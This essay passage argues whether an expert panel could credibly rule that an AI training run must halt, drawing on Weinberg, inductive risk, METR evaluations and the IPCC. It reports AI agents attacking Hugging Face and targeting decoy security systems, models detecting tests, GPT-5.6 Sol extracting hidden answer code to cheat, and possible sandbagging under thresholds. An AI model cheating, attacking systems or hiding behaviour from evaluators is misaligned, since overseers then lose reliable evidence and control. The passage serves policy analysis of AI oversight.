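Requiring unanimity would be a mistake, since one panellist with ties to a company could then block every halt. If the panel recorded dissents and disclosed its members' ties to companies, a minister could see whether a split reflected the evidence or those ties. Even if the panel agreed on a model's abilities, someone would still have to decide what to do about them. Steingrüber and Baum, who write about the values that developers build into AI systems, suspect that neither experts nor the public should settle such questions alone. They describe ways to divide the work, such as letting the public say which considerations matter and experts add any that people have missed.

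### Whether the public wants experts to decide

Even a large majority in favour of an expert panel would not satisfy Estlund's requirement. But a panel depends on people's cooperation, so their actual opinions still matter.

Some voters do want experts to have more power. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, the political scientists Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani studied technocratic attitudes in nine European democracies and identified citizens whose outlook differs from populism. They measured support for expertise separately from hostility to politics and from the belief that ordinary people are unfit to decide. Separating them is useful because someone might support a panel that could halt AI training only out of contempt for politicians. That support could disappear the first time the panel made a controversial ruling and began to look political.

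General distrust of AI is a poor guide to what people think about halts. Lensen says surveys show that New Zealanders are among the people most worried about AI, while figures from companies such as Anthropic suggest they are also among its heaviest users. They might want scientists to monitor the companies but not to shut anything down. Asking whether "independent experts" should be involved in decisions about AI wouldn't help much either, because someone who wants an advisory report and someone who wants a binding halt could both say yes. A better question would be who should prevail if scientists order a halt and the elected government wants to continue. The question should also specify how long the halt would last, because people who support a two-week pause may feel differently about a two-year one.

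## Whether science can settle that an AI capability is dangerous

Experts have the strongest claim to rule on a halt when their science can answer the question at issue. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, argued that many public disputes depend on questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. He called these questions trans-scientific. If the danger of an AI model is such a question, a panel of excellent scientists could study it for years without settling it.

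### Weinberg's three kinds of question

Weinberg's first example was the effect of low-dose radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double their mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, a two-hundredth as much, would raise the rate by half a percent. Regulators had accepted a yearly dose of about this size for some members of the public. Confirming the effect directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%.

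The experiment takes billions of mice because mutations are rare and their number varies by chance. A random count typically varies by about its square root, so if scientists expect 160,000 mutations, the actual count could easily be 400 higher or lower, which is a quarter of one percent. A rise of half a percent only begins to stand out at about that scale, and producing that many mutations requires billions of mice. Weinberg considered raising the dose about thirtyfold, but that would still take some 10 million mice, and scientists would then have to extrapolate from mice to people. He added that no experiment, however large, could prove that something is completely harmless.

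Weinberg's next example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers had estimated its probability at about one in ten million per reactor per year by listing the ways components could fail and combining the known failure rates. Weinberg distrusted such figures because they are so small and because nobody can prove the list of failures is complete. Checking the figure directly would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and engineers should expect only one accident in that time.

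Both questions have answers, and science falls short only because getting them would be too expensive. Weinberg thought science falls short on questions about people because people vary too much. Hydrogen atoms are all alike, but individuals differ and make conscious choices. Social scientists can at best predict how large groups behave on average, but during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to estimate what one man, Nikita Khrushchev, would do. Finally, no measurement can answer questions about what is valuable, such as which fields of research deserve money.

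Weinberg wanted a different institution to handle each part of a dispute. Scientists should first settle whatever they can by experiment and mutual criticism. The remaining factual questions should go to an adversary procedure, a formal hearing where people with opposing views argue and question each other before someone with the power to decide. His model was the American licensing board for nuclear reactors. Choices on which people's values differ should be settled politically. He applied this to a proposed supersonic airliner. Scientists agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, so that part needed no hearing. They were less sure how the plane's exhaust would affect the ozone layer, so a hearing might help. Whether to build the plane was a political decision, since the money could go to other things.

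Scientists tend to dislike adversarial hearings, and Weinberg agreed that lawyers are poor judges of scientific competence. But he thought cross-examination was good at making experts admit the limits of their knowledge. He recalled a bitter argument over low-level radiation in which neither side would say that the question couldn't be resolved. Later critics have argued that people negotiate the border between science and politics rather than discover it, though Weinberg had already conceded that locating it was often the central question. He also discussed the lawyer Harold Green's worry that the public's representatives at reactor hearings usually know less than the company. An AI developer would have the same advantage. Weinberg answered that the regulator's own staff examined each application closely before the hearing. A panel with the power to halt training would likewise need staff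 with deep access to the model.

In a letter to *Minerva*, the journal that published Weinberg's article, a correspondent accepted the idea but thought that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. The letter was also headed *Science and Trans-Science*. A government can reasonably pause training and pay for research if better tests could answer a question within a year. But if no research could ever answer it, a promise to resume "when the science is settled" would amount to a permanent ban.

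### Sorting the questions about an AI model

People who ask whether a model is dangerous may be asking any of four factual questions, and science can answer some of them much better than others.

| Question | What tests can establish | What they leave open | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model do a task in a test? | Whether it did, and whether it does so again | Very little | An ordinary scientific question |
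| Could it do the task with better prompts or tools? | That it could, if someone succeeds | Whether it couldn't, if everyone fails | Trying everything costs too much, and some tools don't exist yet |
| Would it do the task unprompted? | How often it does so under test conditions | How it behaves elsewhere | Its behaviour varies with the situation, and it may recognise a test |
| How likely is a catastrophe if training continues? | Whether some of the necessary steps are possible | The overall probability | Nobody can safely run the experiment, and the result depends on people |

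How much of that risk to accept is one of Weinberg's questions of value.

Better prompts and tools raise the same problem as the mice, because there are too many combinations to try. Testers also can't try software that nobody has written yet, however much money they have. A panel can say that nobody has yet got the model to do the task, and describe how hard people tried.

Predicting whether a model would do something dangerous unprompted seems more like predicting Khrushchev. In some ways it is easier, because testers can copy a model, reset it and put it in the same situation thousands of times. OpenAI did something like this after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the attack happened and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier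 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI noted that these figures describe behaviour under those conditions, not in normal use. In late September it held back Astra's successor because that model did not reliably stay within its authority.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in the latest Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Better disguised tests might solve this, so the limit on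 what science can settle may be temporary. But more capable models may also be better at detecting those tests.

The probability of catastrophe is the hardest to estimate. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should test by experiment whether AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't. Gathering even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any risk. They therefore ask whether theoretical models could replace the experiment. Their test case is the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction.

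A useful theoretical model of that claim would have to meet several conditions. For example, the AI must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings, and harm to people must follow from how the simulated world works, so a game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" would not be informative. For a rigorous proof, experts would also have to find the best strategy for each goal and show that it is the best. Simple decision problems allow this but leave out most of what matters, and a realistic simulation of the world would be far too complex to solve. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the claim is true, but they conclude that the process behind it might be invisible to current scientific methods either way.

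Their conclusion covers only one kind of catastrophe, in which an extremely capable AI pursues the wrong goal. Criminal attacks on a power grid using a model are easier to study, because power grids have been attacked before. But even then, a model's success in a test doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path to a permanent catastrophe into steps. In one version, an AI-driven process does real damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and they decline to estimate the probability of the whole sequence.

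Experts who do give probabilities disagree so much because their differences over each step multiply. Suppose there are five steps, and an optimist gives each a 50% chance if the previous ones have happened, while a pessimist gives each an 80% chance. The optimist's probability for the whole path is about 3% and the pessimist's is about 33%. If a test then proves that the first step would happen, the optimist moves to about 6% and the pessimist to about 41%. Both accept the result, but they are still far apart on whether to stop.

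### What a run of safe trials can prove

Suppose testers give a model 300 chances to do something dangerous and it never does. If its true rate of dangerous behaviour were 1%, and the trials were independent, the chance of 300 safe trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, when no trial shows the behaviour, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of trials.

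A limit of 1% isn't much comfort if people use the model millions of times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Even then, a model that carried out 100 million tasks a day could do the dangerous thing up to 100 times a day.

Three million trials are more practical for AI than for mice. If each took an hour, one copy of the model would take over 340 years to run them all, but 1,000 copies running at once would finish in about four months. A rich company could afford that, so cost alone doesn't stop science from settling the question. The assumptions behind the calculation are a bigger obstacle.

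The calculation works only if the trials resemble the situations the model will meet. If the model recognises that it is in a test, even 3 million safe trials may show little about how it behaves outside one. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in use. Ordinary requests might have produced almost no failures in the same systems. And if one failure could be a catastrophe, testers have to use a simulation, which leaves open whether the model would behave the same way in reality.

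### How good the tests are now

The Singapore Consensus calls AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field". According to Bengio and colleagues, current tests cannot yet rule out a particular harmful capability, and established methods can't show with high confidence the worst that a model might do. They treat the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower limit on how badly a model could behave, and OpenAI treats its own results the same way. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations missed that its GPT-4o model had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

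The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for the British government, had reached a similar view in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues quote its statement that evaluations could not "act as a 'certification' function" by giving confident assurances that a system is safe. They add that small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm.

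Testers have since improved their methods, for example by slightly altering a model's weights to bring out hidden abilities. They have also convincingly demonstrated some worrying skills. Bengio and colleagues report that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. But a test that finds a dangerous ability is still more conclusive than one that doesn't.

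Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and her co-authors review, sees almost the opposite asymmetry. He argues that if a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

The two views are compatible if the test is much easier than the dangerous task. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is very unlikely to guide someone through making one, even with clever prompting, so failing that test is reassuring. Passing it shows little about whether the model is dangerous. Failing a hard test is much less reassuring, because the model might have passed with a better prompt. This helps explain why testing has become less reassuring as models have improved. The best models now pass the easy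 tests, so developers are left with hard ones, where a failure is difficult to interpret.

### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a capability

Developers have responded by announcing that they can't rule a capability out, instead of waiting to show that a model has it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, described the results of a few days of testing on Astra, which was still in development. Those results and its experts' assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its security, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not classified the model as Critical.

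OpenAI had taken a similar approach to biology in June 2025, when its models were nearing the High level. Other companies do the same. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers now say their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

This makes practical sense because OpenAI needed another 25 days to decide that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and the model would have spent those weeks under weaker security if the company had waited to take precautions. The first announcement also turned out to be right, although one case doesn't show how often such announcements will be right.

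The evidence OpenAI published on 1 September shows how much work the stronger finding took. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But the company worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it at a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer itself, and went from an ordinary account on the operating system to full control.

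Other researchers could in principle repeat all of this. But OpenAI's threshold requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the announcement detailed successes against only a few. Nobody has defined how many is "many". OpenAI said it reached its conclusion from the investigation "all together". That is a reasonable way to weigh evidence, but it is closer to what Weinberg called engineering judgement than to measurement.

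"Cannot rule out" involves even more judgement. Taken literally, the phrase applies to every model, since no finite set of tests can prove that a capability is absent. Yet OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical, so at some point it considers the remaining doubt small enough. Scientists can report which tests they ran, how hard they tried to elicit the capability and how close the model came to showing it. How much doubt is too much depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the tests don't measure.

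A halt treaty would have to choose between two standards, which would give developers different incentives. If training stops only when someone proves that a model has a dangerous capability, developers gain by testing lightly. If it stops whenever the expert panel can't rule the capability out, developers have a reason to produce the best evidence they can, but the halt might never end because no evidence could fully meet the standard. Governments that chose the second standard would therefore need to agree in advance on how much testing is enough.

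### Writing a trigger that science can answer

Defenders of expert rulings can reasonably reply that governments can decide in advance which measurable result should stop training, and then ask the panel only whether the model has produced it. The scientists would not have to predict whether the model will cause a catastrophe.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) explain how to write such a trigger in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. They worked at Pattern Labs, which designs AI security tests. In their method, designers start with the decision the test will inform. They then work out who might cause harm and how, and identify the abilities that would help that person most. Finally, they choose a threshold, which should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Experts should settle any disagreement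 about the threshold before the results come in.

For example, suppose officials fear that a power company's software developers might use AI to attack the company from inside. The developers already know how to program and have access to the network, so testing the AI on ordinary programming would reveal little. But they may lack the skill to move from one computer to another without setting off alarms. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether the AI can write code that does this and would probably escape standard security software. Experts can test that, and two teams should get much the same answer.

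Writing the trigger in advance avoids an argument at the final ruling, but it doesn't remove the trans-scientific question. Whoever writes the trigger still has to judge whether the measured ability is a good indicator of the danger, and it can fail to be one in several ways.

A model may pass or fail a test for the wrong reason. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find a software flaw. The model may remember the flaw from its training data or, if it has internet access, look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents the lookup but makes the test unrealistic, because real attackers are online. A fixed trigger based on the public test that Astra aced would have had this problem, and OpenAI had to replace that test within weeks.

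A test may also measure an ability that is only loosely related to the harm. An AI's ability to answer biology questions is easy to test but shows little about whether a novice could make a weapon with its help. Righetti's solution, according to Scholefield and colleagues, is to start from the evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public to stop development, and work backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial that compares what novices can do with and without the AI's help. Such a trial would be much more convincing than a quiz, but the novices would have to do a substitute task, because no responsible laboratory would let them make a real weapon. It would probably also take months, during which training would either continue or stop without a ruling.

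A measure can also stop working once something important depends on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. If a score of 80 on a particular test triggers a halt, a developer has a strong incentive to score 79. It could openly remove some knowledge from the training data, which might make the model safer, or it could train the model to do badly on that kind of question, which would leave the danger in place. Companies can also change the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that some have recently revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds.

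The Hugging Face attack shows that even a carefully written halt trigger can miss dangerous behavior. OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical when its agents broke in, so its trigger had not been met. According to OpenAI, Astra, the first model to reach that level, took no part in the attack. In the decoy tests, the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more often than Astra. A trigger based only on capability would have stopped Astra and let GPT-5.6 Sol continue.

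The capability trigger still has some use, because a more capable model could do more damage if someone stole it or if it turned out to behave well only in tests. But the trigger measured only how much a model can do, which is separate from how likely the model is to do it and easier to measure.

Computing power is even easier to measure, but it tracks the danger less closely. Scholefield and colleagues explain that models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, but this is an observed pattern that may not always hold. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less, so an inspector's count gradually becomes less useful even though it stays exact. Some researchers therefore want to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months.

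One remedy is to put the trigger well below the point where people expect danger. Similarly, engineers who aren't sure how strong a new alloy is make the part thicker than it probably needs to be. Gekker and colleagues recommend also measuring abilities somewhat short of the threshold, so that testers can see a model approaching it. A wide margin would catch more dangerous models but also stop more harmless ones. How wide to make it depends on which of these mistakes people would rather make.

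Weinberg also suggested changing the technology so that the unanswerable question matters less. Scientists never settled whether the permitted dose of radiation was harmful, but engineers learned to build reactors that kept exposure to a hundredth of that dose or less, and regulators lowered the limit. AI developers could similarly make a model's intentions matter less by restricting what it can reach during training. Checking whether a computer network has an outside connection is much easier than predicting whether a model would attack someone. The check can still fail, as it did at OpenAI in September, but engineers can find and fix a flaw like that, whereas nobody knows how to fix an unreliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

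How well a written trigger works therefore depends on the kind of danger. In cybersecurity, the test is almost the same as the harm, since a model that breaks into a real, well-protected browser has done what people fear. In biology, answering questions is far from making a weapon, though a careful trial can narrow the gap. The gap is widest for the danger that people will lose control of an AI. Researchers can measure separate abilities that might contribute to this, such as an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers or resist being shut down. But Bengio and colleagues say these results don't show that current systems could escape control altogether, and that assessing the risk is more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. A scientific panel could credibly rule that a model had met a cybersecurity trigger, but a ruling on loss of control would rest mostly on a forecast.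 People who disagreed with the forecast could ask why the panel's view should prevail over theirs.

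## Value judgments inside a scientific finding

Before a panel can say that a model is dangerous, it has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on which mistake it would rather make. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the argument behind it began earlier, as a dispute about whether scientists can do their work without making value judgments.

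### Rudner and Jeffrey

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner started from two premises that most scientists would grant: they accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, and no amount of evidence completely verifies one. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

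Some of Rudner's opponents thought scientists could avoid the problem by reporting a probability and letting others decide whether it was high enough. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which also requires deciding that the evidence is good enough.

Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. If a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus, a doctor who wants to inoculate children has to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, her standard will be wrong for one of them. If she gives both the same probability, each can decide for themselves. Rudner had objected that assigning a probability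 already means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept those hypotheses either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view, which needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability.

Different groups also use the same finding about an AI model for different decisions. If a panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can break into hospital computers, hospitals have good reason to update their software that night, even if a government wants more evidence before it stops the training run.

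### How sure a panel has to be

Jeffrey used a standard rule for rational choice, which is to take the action with the best expected result. This rule determines exactly how sure a panel must be to order a halt. Let F be the loss from a needless halt and M the loss from a missed danger, each compared with the right decision.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | F |
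| Continue | M | 0 |

If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and continuing has an expected cost of p × M. Halting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless halt, the panel should halt training when the probability of danger is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A panel that puts the probability at 5% would halt training in the second case but not the first, on the same evidence.

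Only the ratio of M to F matters, so people only have to say how many needless halts they would accept to avoid one missed danger, without putting a monetary value on a catastrophe. The formula can also be used to infer that ratio from a threshold. A treaty that stopped every run with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe would imply that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless halt, even if its negotiators never mentioned a ratio.

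The probability of danger needed to justify a halt also depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless two-week halt, and the harm of a halt grows in proportion to its length. A needless six-month halt is then 13 times as bad as a two-week one, and the required probability rises from 1% to about 12%. The same 5% estimate would justify a two-week halt but not a six-month one, provided two weeks were enough to deal with the danger.

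The formula is less useful if nobody can defend a number for p. Jeffrey noted that the leading school of statisticians thought this was often so. One alternative was the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If a missed danger is worse than a needless halt, the rule requires halting every run, whatever the tests found. Jeffrey thought minimax was too pessimistic in general but might suit some decisions, though he couldn't say which. A large enough M has almost the same effect in the formula. If someone thinks human extinction would be a million times worse than a needless halt, the formula lets a run continue only if the risk is below about one in a million, and no current test could show that.

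### Choices made before the conclusion

Jeffrey assumed that scientists could work out the probability without making value judgments of their own. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas argues that scientists make such judgments much earlier, when they choose their methods, classify their data and interpret the results.

Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. They gave rats dioxin for two years and then checked their livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results, so other pathologists re-examined the same slides, once in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Among the 50 female rats that received the middle dose, the first evaluation found 20 with tumours, the second found 27 and the third found 9. Seven pathologists carried out the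 third evaluation, and they disagreed so often that they resorted to majority votes. Maine loosened its dioxin limits after the third evaluation.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some tumours, and the public may be exposed to more dioxin. Calling them all tumours will make dioxin look worse than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved this, because the borderline cases were not spread evenly. Most were at the higher doses, where other liver damage revealed the dose.

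Douglas points out that public decision-makers never see these choices. By the time a regulator reads "9 out of 50", somebody has already decided what to do about the doubtful slides. Even if a legislature told a halt panel exactly how to weigh F against M in its final ruling, the panel's staff would still make many earlier decisions. Douglas thinks the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence scientists should demand, but wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it.

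### Three results for one model

In June 2026 the same problem affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of its tasks, then calculates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

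METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had evaluated with the same supporting software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
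| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Its tasks gave reliable measurements only up to about 16 hours, and excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure was about the same as the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6's, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

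If a treaty had required a halt at a time horizon of 40 hours, training would have continued under METR's usual method and stopped under either of the others. The best method depends partly on what the trigger is for. If governments want to know whether a model can do long projects properly, cheating should count as failure. If they are worried about models that get around restrictions, counting cheating as failure is odd, because it makes a model look safer for breaking the rules. But if the treaty doesn't specify the trigger's purpose, the testers have to choose the method, and a tester who is more afraid of missing a danger has a reason to prefer the higher figure.

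Scoring doesn't always matter this much. When METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. Even in June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

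However, judgment matters more as models approach the limits of a test. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to its analysts' choices, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is still titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

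### Reporting the doubt

The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks scientists can avoid most of these value judgments by hedging. They can give a range, repeat the analysis under different assumptions, or say only that a result is possible given what they know, rather than declare a substance harmful or harmless. If they hedge enough, their statement becomes as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic, and nobody needs to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. Elected officials can then decide how cautious to be. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which tells them to make weaker statements when the evidence is weaker.

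METR's June report is a good example of what he recommends. It gave all three results and explained where they came from, so readers could see that the scoring method had changed the answer. They could not have seen this if METR had published only the 11.3-hour result.

Douglas had already objected that hedging doesn't remove the value judgment, because a scientist still has to decide that her description of the uncertainty is accurate enough. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also thinks that scientific advisers can't avoid such judgments, for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate their results. Betz has a good answer to Douglas, since some doubts are too small to affect any decision. Steele's point is harder to answer in the case of a halt ruling. An official can read three estimates and then decide, but if a treaty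 makes the finding itself stop the run, the scientists have to give a yes or a no.

METR's November study of Anthropic shows the difficulty. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, gives the central estimate as 1.9. If a halt trigger required the pace to double, people who feared a missed danger would say the range reached the trigger, and people who feared a needless halt would say the central estimate fell just short. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

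### Who sets the costs

Whoever sets F and M has made much of the halt decision. If reasonable people put the ratio of M to F anywhere between 9 and 99, they will all halt when the probability is 20% and all continue when it is 0.5%. Between 1% and 10%, the decision depends on which ratio they choose, and skill at testing models doesn't help them choose it. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) cites Holman and Wilholt's view that one purpose of keeping values out of science is to let people use its results even if they don't share the scientists' values. People who would have chosen a different ratio can't use a finding this way if its ratio is hidden.

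Developers mostly make this choice now. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

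Governments could instead let the panel set the ratio between the harm of an unnecessary halt and the harm of a catastrophe. The panel could adjust the ratio to the particular danger, the length of the halt and what rivals were doing, which no treaty could foresee in full. But its members would be deciding how much other people should lose to avoid a catastrophe, and a company that objected to the ruling could not tell whether it disagreed with the panel about the evidence or about the ratio. If governments choose this option, they should at least require the panel to publish its ratio before it sees the test results.

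A treaty could set the ratio of F to M beforehand. The ratio would then have a better claim to legitimacy, because elected governments could debate and ratify it before anyone knew whose run it would stop. Negotiators would not have to agree on F and M themselves. One government might want a 1% bar because it fears extinction and another because it expects halts to do little harm, and both could sign. Citizens could also set the ratio instead of diplomats. But F and M change, and a bar that suits a short halt may be far too low for a long one, so the treaty would need different bars for different dangers and lengths of halt. It would also need a rule for doubtful results, such as counting cheating as success when the danger is that a model might escape its restrictions.

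The panel could instead report what follows from several values. For each probability of danger p, it could give a single break-even ratio, (1 − p) / p. At 5%, the panel would say that the run should stop if a missed danger is more than 19 times as bad as a needless halt. It could do the same for each disputed method. If one way of scoring a test gave a probability of 2% and another gave 12%, the break-even ratios would be 49 and about 7. Someone who thought a missed danger was more than 49 times as bad as a needless halt would stop the run under both methods, and someone who thought it was less than 7 times as bad would continue under both. The choice of method would matter only to people in between.

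This option is the most transparent of the three, but an official who wanted training to continue could wait for the report and then choose a ratio that allowed it. The second and third options work better together. The treaty would fix the bars in advance, and the panel would publish its probability, the break-even ratio and the effect of each disputed method. An official who wanted to depart from the agreed bar would then have to do so publicly. The treaty should also say what happens when the bar falls between the results of two defensible methods. A halt of a few weeks, with further testing, would be a sensible default.

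## The rule that assessments should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

Scientists who advise governments often work under a rule that they may describe a problem and the options for dealing with it, but not recommend one. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to assess research on climate change. Its reports must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the UN has given its scientific panel on AI almost the same instruction. A panel whose findings could stop a training run would find the rule attractive, because it could say that it only reported facts and that somebody else had decided the consequences.

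### What the rule means

The IPCC has worded the rule in more than one way. In its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) says reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) calls them "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". The first version is stricter, because a statement can help one side of a political argument without prescribing anything, as when an author writes that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than a ban on coal.

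The rule has partly political origins. In its first round of work, from 1988 to 1990, the IPCC debated policy as well as science. The geographer Mahony writes in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that several developing countries were wary of designing climate policy in a body where participants from rich countries outnumbered their own. In 1990 governments created a separate committee to negotiate a climate treaty, and the IPCC came to see itself more firmly as a scientific body. Keeping the experts out of policy therefore protected countries that had few experts on the panel.

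The treaty that came out of those negotiations commits its members to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Governments then asked the IPCC what science could contribute to deciding what counts as dangerous. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001) stated that science could provide essential evidence, but that such decisions were "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". It also stated that the basis for the judgment would vary between regions, since a drought that one country can adapt to may ruin another. The IPCC (2007) kept to this position, writing that science could only partly support a definition of danger.

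Governments agreed in 2010 to aim for less than 2°C of warming, 18 years after they adopted the UN climate treaty. An AI training run lasts months, so governments that want to decide for themselves what counts as a dangerous capability would have to do so before the run begins.

The IPCC's authors refused to define danger, but reviewers still criticised how they presented it. Their 2001 assessment included a chart, nicknamed the "burning embers", that used blurred colours to show how the risk of different impacts grew as temperatures rose. They hoped politicians would use it to judge for themselves what was dangerous. Mahony reports that a reviewer for the US government thought even implying there was enough evidence for that judgment came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the chart put the start of dangerous impacts far too late. When the authors revised the chapter for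 the next assessment, a German reviewer wanted more about the proposed 2°C limit, and an American one found the whole chapter too prescriptive.

### How governments approve the wording

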